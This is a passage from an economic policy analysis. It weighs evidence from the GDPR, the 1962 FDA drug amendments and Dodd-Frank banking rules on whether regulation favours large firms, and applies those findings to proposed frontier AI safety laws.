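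The criticism is less damaging to the result for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which is hard to attribute to Google's policies. The decline began before the GDPR was enforced. Developers may have been preparing for a law they knew was coming, or interest in making apps may already have been fading.

The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers may not report their own motives accurately, and the survey did not include those who had left the business. Still, it is direct evidence that compliance costs pushed some small products out of the market.

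### Investment in startups and the cost of data

Investors can also decide whether a new company enters a market. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in European and American startups before and after the law. The journal publisher's summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021), reports that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States. The fall was about 30% for companies up to three years old and 31% for those that relied more on data.

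Comparing Europe with the United States helps to rule out a worldwide fall in investment as the explanation, but it may exaggerate the GDPR's effect. If an investor moves money from a European startup to an American one, the comparison counts the move twice, once as a loss in Europe and once as a gain in the United States.

Later work suggests that American and EU investors responded differently. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in American startups. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. American investors also became more likely to join deals that a European investor led, possibly because distant investors found it harder to judge whether a startup complied and relied on a local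 partner to do so. Legal uncertainty can apparently reduce a young company's funding before it has paid much for compliance, although neither study measured concentration.

The clearest evidence on costs for established companies comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026). The paper uses a global cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare companies operating only within the EU with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the American ones.

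The researchers then estimated how much more expensive data had become. A company that finds data costly will store less of it for each hour of computing. They used cloud prices, the company's past behaviour and the trend in its industry in the United States to predict this amount. If the company stored less than predicted, they attributed the difference to a hidden cost that the GDPR had added to the price of storage.

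On average, this cost was equivalent to a 22% rise in the price of data. The figure was 28% for software companies and 15% for manufacturers. It was also higher for smaller companies, so they bore a heavier burden per unit of data even before counting fixed compliance costs.

The effect on total costs was much smaller, because most companies spend little on data. Variable production costs rose by about 0.6% for software companies and 0.1% for manufacturers. Even if the price of data rose twice as much for a small software company as for the average one, its variable costs would rise by only a little over 1%. That could matter to a company that barely breaks even, but few others would leave the market over it.

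These estimates exclude fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, which the free-entry model suggests are more likely to reduce the number of firms. Demirer and colleagues cite survey estimates that compliance cost $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Compliance therefore took a smaller share of a large business's revenue only if that revenue was more than about 41 times a smaller business's, which is likely for the biggest companies but not for every large one.

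### How far the evidence applies to AI

The GDPR has no minimum size threshold and, according to Jiménez Hernández, affects more than 20 million companies. Frontier safety laws cover only a handful of developers. The closest parallel to the app developer who gave up a small product would be a startup training a modest model, which a narrow frontier law would exempt. The findings on apps and startup investment are therefore poor evidence against such a law. They are more relevant to a law with a low coverage threshold, or to one so unclear that investors cannot tell which companies it will cover.

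A narrow AI safety law is also less likely than the GDPR to concentrate the market through customers' choices. Websites risked penalties under the GDPR for their vendors' conduct, but a bank that uses an AI model would not break a narrow safety law if the developer failed to publish a safety framework. The bank might still prefer a large developer if regulators could withdraw a model from the market, because it would not want to rebuild its software at short notice.

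The AI rules most like the GDPR are those for the many companies that use models in their own products or decisions. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, to oversee the system and keep its logs. An employer has to rely on its supplier for much of the information it needs to comply. If the employer could also be fined or sued when the system goes wrong, it would be in much the same position as websites were when the GDPR took effect in 2018.

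Such an employer might well choose a leading AI company as the safer legal option. A large supplier can provide standard compliance documents, and customers can rely more on its promise to cover their legal costs because it has the money to do so. Exempting small AI developers from safety duties would not remove this advantage, and could increase it if customers took the exemption as a sign that nobody had checked the product. The GDPR studies did not cover how companies choose AI suppliers, so this is a prediction by analogy.

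The effect might also be weaker in AI. The average website had 14.5 vendors, so it could drop several and still operate, whereas a company that relies on one AI model can only keep it or switch. In the smaller categories that Johnson and colleagues studied, where websites tended to use a single vendor, concentration rose by 9% among security vendors but fell by about 5% among suppliers of customer-service tools and of "native" advertising, which imitates the content around it. The figures for such small categories could easily reflect the decisions of a few websites.

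The headline 17% figure is a poor guide to how large the effect could be, because it comes from a market with an HHI of only 146. Hosting, audience measurement and social media were already concentrated, as AI is, and their HHI rose by 2% to 6%. In a market with an HHI of 2,950, like the five-company example used earlier, an increase of that size would be about 70 to 170 points. American regulators treat a rise of around 100 points in such a market as a reason to examine a merger, so the effect could be large enough to matter. The increase had disappeared in all three categories by December 2018, though it might last longer under an AI law that regulators enforced from the start.

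## What drug regulation did to small and large pharmaceutical firms

American drug law is the closest precedent for proposals that governments should approve AI models before release, because a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. European privacy law does not require a company to get a regulator's approval before launching a website.

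In 1938, after an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. A company could start selling its drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Congress made the law much stricter in October 1962 in response to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts how Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, had refused to approve thalidomide for lack of evidence, despite intense pressure from the company that wanted to sell it.

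The 1962 amendments required companies to prove in well-controlled clinical trials that a drug was effective, in addition to showing that it was safe. They also gave the FDA control over the trials, and companies had to submit animal test results and a plan for the human trials before giving a new drug to people. The amendments ended the 60-day rule, so a company had to wait for the FDA's decision, however long it took.

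The 1938 law required approval before sale but had not held back new drugs, and the decline followed the later, stricter law. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) reports that under the 1938 law the FDA took seven months on average to review a drug, and that by the end of the 1950s companies were introducing a record number, more than 50 a year. ("Ethical" was the industry's word for prescription drugs.)

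### How much of the decline the law caused

Companies introduced 233 drugs with active ingredients new to the United States market between 1957 and 1961, 93 in the next five years, and 76 in the five after that. Meanwhile, the FDA's average review time rose from 7 months to 27. By one estimate, the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known early estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs varied with demand, which he measured by prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then predicted how many drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall in actual introductions to the law.

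*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) objects that Peltzman's method counts the effects of anything else that changed at the same time as effects of the law. Chemists may already have made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide may have made doctors reluctant to prescribe new drugs, and companies reluctant to develop them, even without a new law. Advances in toxicology had also made safety tests more expensive, and some companies would have run them anyway to protect their reputations.

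Another economist, Martin Baily, tried to separate the law's effect from that of the shortage of easy discoveries. His estimates imply that the law nearly quadrupled the research spending needed for each new drug. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, his measure of the shortage no longer had a statistically significant effect, so his method could not reliably separate the two causes.

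Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain because a worldwide shortage of discoveries and the shock of thalidomide should have affected both countries. Britain began to review the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. They measured how many new drugs each country's laboratories produced for a given amount of research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this measure fell to about a sixth of its starting level in the United States and to about a third in Britain.

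A regression gave a similar answer. In its simplest form, the model for the years after 1960 was

log(new drugs ÷ research spending) = constant + b × D − 0.15 × years since 1960

Here D is 0 before 1962 and 1 from then on. The researchers took 0.15 from the British decline of about 15% a year, and assumed that American productivity would have fallen at the same rate without the 1962 law. They estimated b at −0.85, which means that the law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by about 2.3 (e^0.85). Other versions of the model gave multiples of 1.8 or more. Even on these estimates, the law accounts for little more than a third of the total increase in cost, far less than Peltzman's method implies.

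### What a comparison with Britain can isolate

The comparison controls only for causes that affected both countries equally, and it measures only the difference between two regulated industries. Britain's own safety reviews probably slowed its companies somewhat, and those that wanted to sell in the United States also had to meet the American standard. Both would make the British decline steeper than it would have been without regulation, so Grabowski and colleagues would underestimate the effect of the American law.

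Britain's later experience supports their explanation. Britain introduced its own stricter law in 1971, and its research productivity fell by 58% between 1966–70 and 1970–74, compared with 26% in the United States. However, the researchers had only a few years of data for each period.

The comparison is less helpful for deciding which part of the American law mattered, because the law introduced proof of effectiveness and control over trials together, when the FDA was probably becoming more cautious anyway. Productivity in 1962–66 was already less than a quarter of its 1960–61 level, although companies had developed many of the 1962–66 drugs before the law passed. A cautious regulator can slow approvals without new legal powers. The effect of an AI approval law is therefore hard to predict from its text, since so much depends on how the agency uses it.

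### Which firms lost

Grabowski and Vernon also examined which companies the new drugs came from. They measured each company's innovation by the sales of its new drugs in their first three full years on the market.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four most innovative firms' share of innovation | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
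| Four largest firms' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The number of firms would have fallen somewhat just because there were fewer drugs. If the original 233 drugs had been spread evenly across the 51 firms, a random cut to 76 drugs would have left about 43 firms with at least one. The drugs were not spread evenly, so chance alone would have left fewer firms, and it is hard to say how much of the fall to 23 needs another explanation.

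The change in the largest firms' share is harder to dismiss. New drugs from the four firms with the most sales earned about $293 million in the first period and $354 million in the last, while earnings from other firms' new drugs fell from $927 million to $373 million. Nearly all of the shift came after 1966, which makes sense if the law took time to affect drugs already in development. But the last period includes only 76 drugs, so one or two very successful products could account for much of the change.

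The same four firms' share of total sales hardly changed. New drugs were a small part of the market by then, and those introduced from 1967 to 1971 made up only 5.5% of sales at the end of the period. Someone who looked only at market shares would have concluded that the law had no effect on concentration.

Grabowski and Vernon argue that multinational companies coped best because they could sell a drug abroad while they waited for the FDA. In the early 1960s, two thirds of the American discoveries sold in Britain had gone on sale in the United States first. By 1972–74, about two thirds had either gone on sale in Britain first or not reached the American market at all. A small company could license its drug to a foreign one, but finding a partner and agreeing on terms was expensive. To sell an unapproved drug abroad itself, a company needed a factory overseas, because American law banned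 the export of such drugs. AI developers would not face that obstacle, since even a small one can offer a model abroad over the internet if the law allows it.

The strongest finding about firm size comes from *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990). Lacy Glenn Thomas, who had worked on the earlier comparison with Britain, again used British productivity trends to estimate how the FDA affected American firms with different research budgets. Smaller firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms' productivity fell only slightly, and they apparently gained overall because they had less competition and sold more.

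The free-entry model predicts this pattern for a market with a few strong leaders and a fringe of weak competitors. It is also the best historical support for critics of AI safety law, because the rule was a genuine safety measure and the largest companies still seem to have profited from it. However, drug research may have been getting harder for small laboratories everywhere, for scientific reasons. Adjusting for the average British trend would not remove that effect, because the average does not distinguish between small firms and large ones.

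### Why a neutral regulator may favour familiar firms

Large companies also got their drugs through the FDA faster. Economists often took this as a sign of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets a rule or regulator to serve its interests. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) offers another explanation by modeling a regulator that no company has captured but that still approves familiar companies' products sooner.

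The regulator in his model does not know how dangerous a new product is and learns more the longer it studies the evidence. It can approve at any time but cannot take the decision back, because the public will blame it for a dangerous product even after a recall. Waiting is therefore valuable, especially when the regulator knows little. It approves once its estimate of the danger is low enough, and the less certain it is, the lower that estimate must be.

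A product's danger depends partly on the product and partly on the care its maker takes. For a company with no record, the regulator is uncertain about both. Its uncertainty after t months of review is

1 ÷ (1/V + t/σ²)

V is the regulator's initial uncertainty, measured as a variance, and σ² reflects how noisy the evidence is. If products and companies each contribute a variance of 1 and σ² is 12, the regulator starts with a variance of 2 for a product from an unknown company, but close to 1 for a product from a company it knows well. The regulator needs six months of evidence to become as certain about the unknown company's product as it was about the familiar company's on the first day.

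Carpenter shows that a company with a slightly worse safety record than average may win approval sooner than one with no record, because the regulator knows it better. This is worrying for safety, since the regulator would be favouring an incumbent it has some reason to distrust over a newcomer that may well be more careful.

In Carpenter's model, the first companies to treat a disease also have an advantage. Patients with no treatment press the regulator to act quickly, and the pressure eases once they have one. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, and generally took longer to approve later ones. Work by the economist Joseph DiMasi and his colleagues suggests that large companies tend to enter new markets first, which would give them this advantage.

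Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested these ideas on 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Unlike most earlier researchers, they included drugs that the agency had not approved. Leaving those drugs out would have hidden more than half of larger companies' advantage, because about a quarter of the smallest companies' drugs never won approval.

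After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved over 40% of the drugs from companies in the top sales category and only 15% of those from small companies. In the statistical model, expected review time is about two years longer for the smallest companies than for the largest. Most of that difference is among smaller companies, since a company with $5.8 billion in sales could expect to wait only about two months less than one with $2.1 billion.

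The researchers then controlled for the number of drugs each company had previously submitted, as a measure of how well the FDA knew it. This reduced the estimated effect of size by about 30%, and by up to 55% once they also allowed for mergers, which combine the records of two companies. Media coverage and well-organised patient groups explained another 15% to 20%. Together, these factors account for as much as 70% of the large companies' advantage.

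Political influence explained approval times much less well. Foreign companies, which cannot contribute directly to American election campaigns, got their approvals about two months sooner than American ones. Older companies waited longer than younger ones of the same size and experience. Lobbying spending had no consistent effect once the researchers controlled for past submissions, but this test is weak because they had to use lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 for the whole period.

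A company's number of past submissions may reflect its skill at writing applications as well as the regulator's knowledge. Carpenter and colleagues think this skill matters less, partly because older companies had no advantage, but they accept that the evidence is not conclusive. They also could not observe the drugs that small companies gave up on before applying. Clinical trials have usually taken more than half of the time needed to bring a drug to market, so the FDA's largest effect on small companies may have come before the review began.

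The two explanations call for different remedies. If large companies owe their advantage to lobbying, a law could limit their contact with the regulator. If the regulator knows less about small companies, limiting contact would not help, but paying for independent tests of newcomers' products might. The effect of familiarity also seems to depend on how an agency works. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, and the estimated effect of each past submission then fell by half, although the advantage of size remained.

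An agency that approved AI models would quickly become familiar with the leading developers, which release new models several times a year. A newcomer would have no record with the agency, so its first model might well wait longest for approval. The newcomer would face this delay in addition to the cost of compliance, even if the agency treated every company fairly.

### The licensing route

In the 1960s, a handful of multinationals were on course to discover nearly all new drugs, but biotechnology then created a new generation of small companies. Genentech, founded in 1976, found a way to make human insulin in bacteria and licensed it to Eli Lilly, which won FDA approval in 1982. BioNTech developed its Covid-19 vaccine in partnership with Pfizer, a far larger company with the staff to run a trial on tens of thousands of people. By the usual industry counts, small companies now originate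 more than half of the new drugs approved in the United States.

In the arrangements Carpenter and colleagues describe, one company discovers a drug and licenses it to a second, which pays some money at the start and more as the drug passes each stage of development. A third company may sell the finished product. Usually only one of them applies to the FDA. The discovering company can therefore avoid most of the trial costs and the disadvantage of being unknown to the regulator.

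Their own data suggest that the industry had opened up considerably. More than 200 companies submitted drugs between 1979 and 2000, while only 23 had introduced one between 1967 and 1971. This comparison overstates the change, because the later period is four times as long and includes drugs that failed. Established companies also still mattered a great deal, since the average drug came from a 66-year-old company.

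The early studies may have been right about the law's effect under the technology and business arrangements of the time, but both later changed. New science gave small companies valuable discoveries to sell, and patents let them show these to a large company without losing control of them. Small companies survived, but many came to depend on a large partner to bring their discoveries to patients. The law may have encouraged this division of labour by making the last stages of development so expensive.

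AI has some similar arrangements. Microsoft has sold products built on OpenAI's models, and a startup with a promising technique can sell itself to a leading developer. But licensing helps a drug company because the early work is relatively cheap and the regulated stage is very expensive. In frontier AI, training costs far more than the safety tests now in use, so a partner that paid for the tests would remove only a small part of the barrier to entry. Training methods are also harder to protect than molecules, so a leading developer might no longer need a startup once the startup had explained its method.

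Licensing might help a startup that has trained a capable model but cannot afford a long approval process. A larger company could test the model, apply for approval and take legal responsibility for it. This would only work if the law let the startup transfer its duties to the larger company.

Even then, licensing would preserve competition in ideas more than competition between companies that release frontier models. This matters for the second half of the critics' argument. If hundreds of startups develop ideas and three companies decide what to release, the market may innovate like an open one, but any race to release models would still be among those three.

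### What the law did for patients

Entrenchment has to be weighed against the law's benefits. The 1962 amendments also ordered a review of drugs the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Thirty expert panels examined about 3,400 products and found that only 12% were effective for everything their makers claimed. After further trials and many court cases, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs did not work.

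An ineffective drug can be dangerous if a patient takes it in place of one that works. The FDA recognised this even before 1962, and sometimes demanded proof that a new drug for a deadly disease was effective if a good treatment already existed. Individual doctors are badly placed to judge whether a drug works. The NBER's *Research Summary Fall 2006* (2006) explains that establishing a drug's safety and effectiveness takes carefully designed studies of large numbers of patients, which an expert agency can in theory oversee efficiently on everyone's behalf. FDA approval also helps small firms by giving doctors a reason to trust a drug from a company they have never heard of.

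Peltzman was more sceptical about the benefits. He found, from the judgments of hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association, that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. The FDA's figure is much higher partly because its review also covered new combinations and versions of existing drugs, while Peltzman counted only new active ingredients. The FDA was also assessing a law that had greatly increased its own powers, although most experts on the panels came from outside the agency.

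Even by the FDA's figure, a drop in ineffective drugs explains only part of the decline in new drugs. If a third of the 233 drugs from 1957–61 did not work, about 155 did. Companies introduced only 93 drugs in the next five years, so the number of effective ones fell by at least 40%. The law did not cause all of that decline, but the part it did cause was a loss to patients. Grabowski and colleagues cite work by the pharmacologist William Wardell, who found that useful drugs were reaching Britain before the United States.

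The benefit to safety is harder to measure, and thalidomide is a more complicated example than it seems. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, when dozens of companies were introducing new drugs. Her success is a strong argument for requiring approval before sale, but not for the proof of effectiveness that Congress added in 1962. However, the 1938 law let the company give thalidomide to nearly 20,000 Americans while its application was pending, and the FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States. The 1962 law closed this gap by giving the FDA control over trials. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap, because a developer could use a dangerous model internally before any regulator had seen it.

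## What banking rules did to small banks

The United States still has more than 4,000 banks, and regulators publish detailed accounts for each, so researchers can study what regulation costs large and small companies more closely than they can in the drug industry. Most of the debate concerns the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Congress intended the law to restrain the largest banks, but R Street argues that it instead sped up the loss of smaller ones.

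### What small banks report spending

*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) contains the longest record of compliance costs by bank size. Thomas Siems is chief economist of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of the state officials who regulate banks. Every year from 2015 to 2024, the association asked community banks, which are mostly small and lend locally, what share of their spending in each of five categories went to compliance. Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year, about a tenth of the country's community banks. Siems compared the smallest quarter of the banks that answered with the largest quarter.

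| Type of expense | Share spent on compliance, smallest quarter of banks (lowest and highest year) | Share spent on compliance, largest quarter of banks (lowest and highest year) |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |

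The smallest quarter of banks reported a higher share than the largest quarter in every category in every year, although the difference in legal costs was statistically significant only in 2017. In 2024, banks in the largest quarter had more than $922 million in assets, while those in the smallest had less than $188 million. The survey shows differences among community banks and does not compare them with the largest national banks.

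*Scale Matters* (2016), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used an earlier round of the survey to estimate total costs at 469 banks in 2014. It found that banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of their running costs (all expenses other than interest). Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

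These averages imply that the larger banks had about 33 times the running costs of the smallest ones, but only 11 times the compliance costs. If compliance were a purely fixed cost, the larger banks would have spent the same amount as the smallest, about $163,800, or less than 0.3% of their running costs. So compliance costs rise as a bank grows, but much more slowly than its other costs. Small banks are at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than the fixed-cost model implies.

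The St. Louis Fed found no sign that larger banks spend relatively less because they comply less well. In the confidential ratings that supervisors give to each bank's management, top ratings were, if anything, more common among the larger banks.

A more serious problem is that bankers estimate these costs themselves. *Too Small to Scale*, Siems and Ross's summary of the ten-year study, acknowledges that one banker may count as compliance what another counts as ordinary operations. Banks that want lighter rules also have a reason to exaggerate. If every bank reported double its true costs, the burden would look twice as high as it is for both the smallest and largest banks, but the ratio between them would still be correct. Exaggeration would overstate small banks' relative burden only if they inflated their costs by a larger factor than large banks did.

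*Regulatory Change and Community Banks* (2020), a study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, used banks' published accounts to compare their running costs. From 1996 to 2019, annual running costs as a share of assets were on average 0.48 percentage points higher at community banks with less than $100 million in assets than at those with more than $500 million. In 2019 the difference was 0.47 points. Small banks therefore have a cost disadvantage, but it was no larger nine years after Dodd-Frank than it had been on average since 1996. The new rules may still have cost small banks money, because the banks may have cut other spending to pay for compliance.

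A small added cost can take a large share of a very small bank's profit. The FDIC cites an estimate that hiring one half-time employee who brings in no revenue would reduce annual profit by 0.14% of assets at the median bank with less than $50 million in assets. The smallest banks in Siems's surveys earned between 0.67% and 1.29% of assets a year, so that hire could cost such a bank a tenth to a fifth of its profit.

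But some of the new rules saved small banks money, which a survey of compliance costs would miss. In 2011, for example, the FDIC changed how it calculates deposit insurance fees, which cut the total for banks with less than $10 billion in assets by a third in a single quarter.

### What banks did to avoid the rules

Researchers can also estimate the cost of a rule from how much companies will give up to avoid it. Dodd-Frank made this possible by adding duties as banks reached certain sizes. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession. It also came under a new consumer protection agency and could no longer charge shops as much for debit card payments. At $50 billion, it faced stricter financial requirements and had to plan each year for its possible failure.

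Stress-testing requirements began at $10 billion in assets, but R Street gives the impression that a bank with $500 million had to meet requirements similar to those for the largest banks.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found that banks clustered just below the thresholds. For every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion before the law and only 0.42 after it. Banks did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the pattern.

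A bank that stays below a threshold gives up some profit. In the researchers' model, the share it loses is

1 − (1 + ln g)/g

Here g is the size the bank would have chosen without the rule, divided by the threshold. For a bank that would have chosen $11 billion, g is 1.1 and the loss is 0.43% of profit. The loss is much smaller than the 9% reduction in assets because each additional dollar of funding costs the bank more than the one before, so the last billion dollars of assets adds very little profit.

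If profits are 1.6% of assets, the average in the data, this loss comes to about $0.75 million a year for an $11 billion bank. A bank that would otherwise have had $10.5 billion in assets loses only about $0.2 million a year by shrinking, while one that would have had $12 billion loses about $2.8 million. If every bank up to $11 billion shrinks and every larger one complies, then shrinking and complying must cost the $11 billion bank the same amount, so the duties must cost about $0.75 million a year.

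Alvero and colleagues used the whole distribution of bank sizes to estimate what size a bank would have chosen if there were no threshold, since this can't be observed. Without a threshold, the number of banks falls smoothly as size increases. The larger the excess of banks just below a threshold, the farther some of them must have shrunk, and the more the duties that begin at the threshold must cost.

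They estimated that the duties that begin at $10 billion in assets cost 0.41% of annual profit, and that those that begin at $50 billion cost another 0.11%. A bank with $50 billion in assets would pay about $4.2 million a year in total, enough to employ 52 compliance officers. Surveys had put the cost of Dodd-Frank much higher. One by the American Action Forum, a policy group, implied about 1.8% of profits, and one by *Bank Director* magazine about 9.9%.

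Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflated their answers to win lighter rules. That may be true, but the two methods also measure different things. The clustering reflects only the cost of duties that begin at a threshold, minus any benefit a bank gets from complying, while a survey can also include the cost of rules that apply to every bank. Nearly all the small banks in Siems's surveys were far below $10 billion, so the low estimates don't show that those banks were exaggerating.

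The result also depends on how quickly profit falls when a bank shrinks. If the $11 billion bank would lose 2% of its profit by shrinking to $10 billion, choosing to shrink would imply that the duties cost it at least that much. The model may understate this loss, for example if the bank has to turn away valuable customers.

A later change in the law supports the method. In 2018 Congress removed many of the duties, and the estimated costs fell as expected, by about half at the $10 billion threshold and almost to zero at $50 billion. The researchers had only a year of data after the change. Banks above $10 billion recorded almost no increase in expenses after Dodd-Frank, but recorded expenses are less informative because a requirement to hold more capital can reduce profit without appearing as an expense.

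Alvero and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate the whole industry. In their simulation, the threshold duties reduced the number of banks by only 0.18% in the long run. The largest banks gained market share even though they faced the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks shrank to avoid the thresholds and fewer small banks entered. Fewer entered because regulation made a bank less valuable to own. The direction of this result supports R Street's argument, but the effect on the number of banks is far too small to explain the actual decline.

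### Why the number of banks fell

R Street reports that the number of community banks fell by 30% between 2012 and 2019. The FDIC's *Structural Change Among Community and Noncommunity Banks* (2020) confirms this, listing 6,802 at the end of 2011 and 4,750 at the end of 2019. But the number of American banks had been falling since 1986, long before Dodd-Frank.

| Average change in the number of banks per year | 1985–2011 | 2012–2019 |
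|---|---|---|
| Mergers between separate companies | −2.3% | −3.3% |
| Mergers of banks with the same owner | −1.5% | −0.6% |
| Failures | −0.7% | −0.2% |
| Other closures | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| New banks | +1.4% | +0.1% |
| Total | −3.2% | −4.3% |

If the earlier rate of 3.2% a year had continued, the number of banks would have fallen by 23% in those eight years. The earlier trend can therefore account for about three quarters of the 30% decline. But it is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without Dodd-Frank, because the earlier period included two banking crises and a large change in the law on bank branches.

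American law had long restricted banks' ability to open branches in other states, so a company that wanted to operate in several states often had to own a separate bank in each. Congress lifted many of these restrictions in 1994, and companies combined the banks they already owned. These mergers reduced the number of banks without removing an independent competitor. This change, followed by online and mobile banking, also let large banks grow quickly in places where they had not operated before.

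Mergers between separate companies do remove a competitor, and they became more common after 2011. From 2014 to 2019, just over 4% of community banks a year sold themselves to an unrelated company or closed voluntarily, compared with a previous peak of 3.7% in 1997. The rate was especially high among the smallest banks. We would expect this if compliance costs led some owners to sell, though competition from online lenders could have had the same effect.

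But larger banks disappeared even faster. By the end of 2019, 36% of the banks that the FDIC did not class as community banks in 2011 had closed or merged, compared with 30% of community banks. Other community banks bought about two thirds of the community banks that closed. Larger banks tended to buy the bigger ones, so they got more than half of the acquired branches.

Market shares also suggest that most of the change came before Dodd-Frank. Community banks held 38% of the industry's assets in 1984, about 14% by 2012, and 12% by 2019. These figures somewhat overstate the decline, because the FDIC may stop counting a bank as a community bank once it expands into enough new areas.

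A bank can also respond to a costly rule by giving up one type of business. Federal agencies issued 36 major rules on home loans between 2008 and 2019. From 2013 to 2019, more than half of the community banks with less than $1 million in home loans reduced them by at least 5% a year, compared with about 11% of all community banks. Small lenders had not cut back so often in any earlier period the FDIC examined. The FDIC could not separate the effect of the rules from that of new technology, but either way, a count of banks would miss this loss of competition.

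### The missing new banks

The largest change after 2011 was the near disappearance of new banks. Investors founded more than 130 a year on average from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014), which reports these figures, tries to estimate how much of the collapse would have happened without new regulation.

One possible cause was the near-zero interest rates after the crisis. A bank earns much of its income from the difference between the interest it charges borrowers and the interest it pays depositors, and this margin tends to shrink when rates are very low. Established banks still have older loans at higher rates, which new banks lack. From 1984 to 2013, the correlation between interest margins and the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 0.92 for new banks and 0.27 for large established banks.

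Adams and Gramlich modelled the number of new banks in each American county each year. Their main model used local population, income, unemployment and borrowers' credit records, and the national interest rate. A separate variable allowed for a change in 2010, when Dodd-Frank became law. The model predicted 136 new banks for 2006. It predicted 34 under the economic conditions of 2013 with no separate change in 2010. Low interest rates and the weak economy alone could therefore explain 75% of the decline.

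When the researchers combined the good economic conditions of 2006 with the change in 2010, the model predicted only nine new banks, a decline of 94%. This and the 75% decline from economic conditions add up to more than 100% because either cause could have deterred the same investor, so it would be a mistake to attribute just the remaining 25% to regulation. If economic conditions remove 75% of new banks and the 2010 change removes 94% of those that remain, about two are left, which is how many opened in 2013.

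The change in 2010 may reflect Dodd-Frank, greater fear of risk after the crisis, or some effect of near-zero interest rates that the model did not capture. Adams and Gramlich could not separate these explanations, so regulation alone might have prevented almost none of the missing banks or more than 90% of them. In 2009 the FDIC began requiring new banks to follow their original business plans for seven years instead of three. That rule cannot explain the whole change, because established banks, which it did not cover, also expanded into new areas far less often after the crisis.

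New banks have been slow to return since economic conditions improved, which suggests that the weak economy and low interest rates were not the main cause of the decline. Investors opened 13 banks in 2019, a rate of 0.2% compared with the earlier average of 1.4%. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates rapidly in 2022, but in the last quarter of 2025 only one new bank opened and 36 merged, according to American Banker's *Banks close 2025 with strong profits, higher lending*. A single quarter is weak evidence, but the industry was profitable at the time, so something other than poor economic conditions was probably keeping investors away.

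Regulation is a plausible explanation for the decline in new banks. New technology is another, since it may have made small local banks less attractive to investors. Investors can also avoid many banking rules by starting a company that lends without taking deposits. If they do, regulation would reduce the number of new lenders by less than the number of new banks.

### Testing cost claims in AI

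AI developers' estimates of their own compliance costs need the same check against behaviour. A developer that expects a law to be ruinous should be willing to give up a lot to avoid it, perhaps by training a smaller model or not offering its product where the law applies. If it could easily do so but doesn't, its compliance costs are probably lower than it claims. Researchers would have to examine such decisions one at a time, because there are far too few frontier developers to repeat the bank study, which used about 40,000 quarterly records.

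A threshold based on training compute would also be easier to avoid than one based on a bank's assets. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can stay below the threshold and still improve its model. If many developers stayed just below it, that would then suggest only a small compliance cost, but it could leave some capable models outside the law.

The banks that shrank were medium-sized. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that has outgrown its startup exemption and might soon challenge Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a law that spares startups could still slow such companies down. The effect on banks was modest, since even the largest bank to stay below the $10 billion threshold gave up only about 9% of its assets. An AI developer might give up more, because a company that is still losing money has no profits to pay for compliance.

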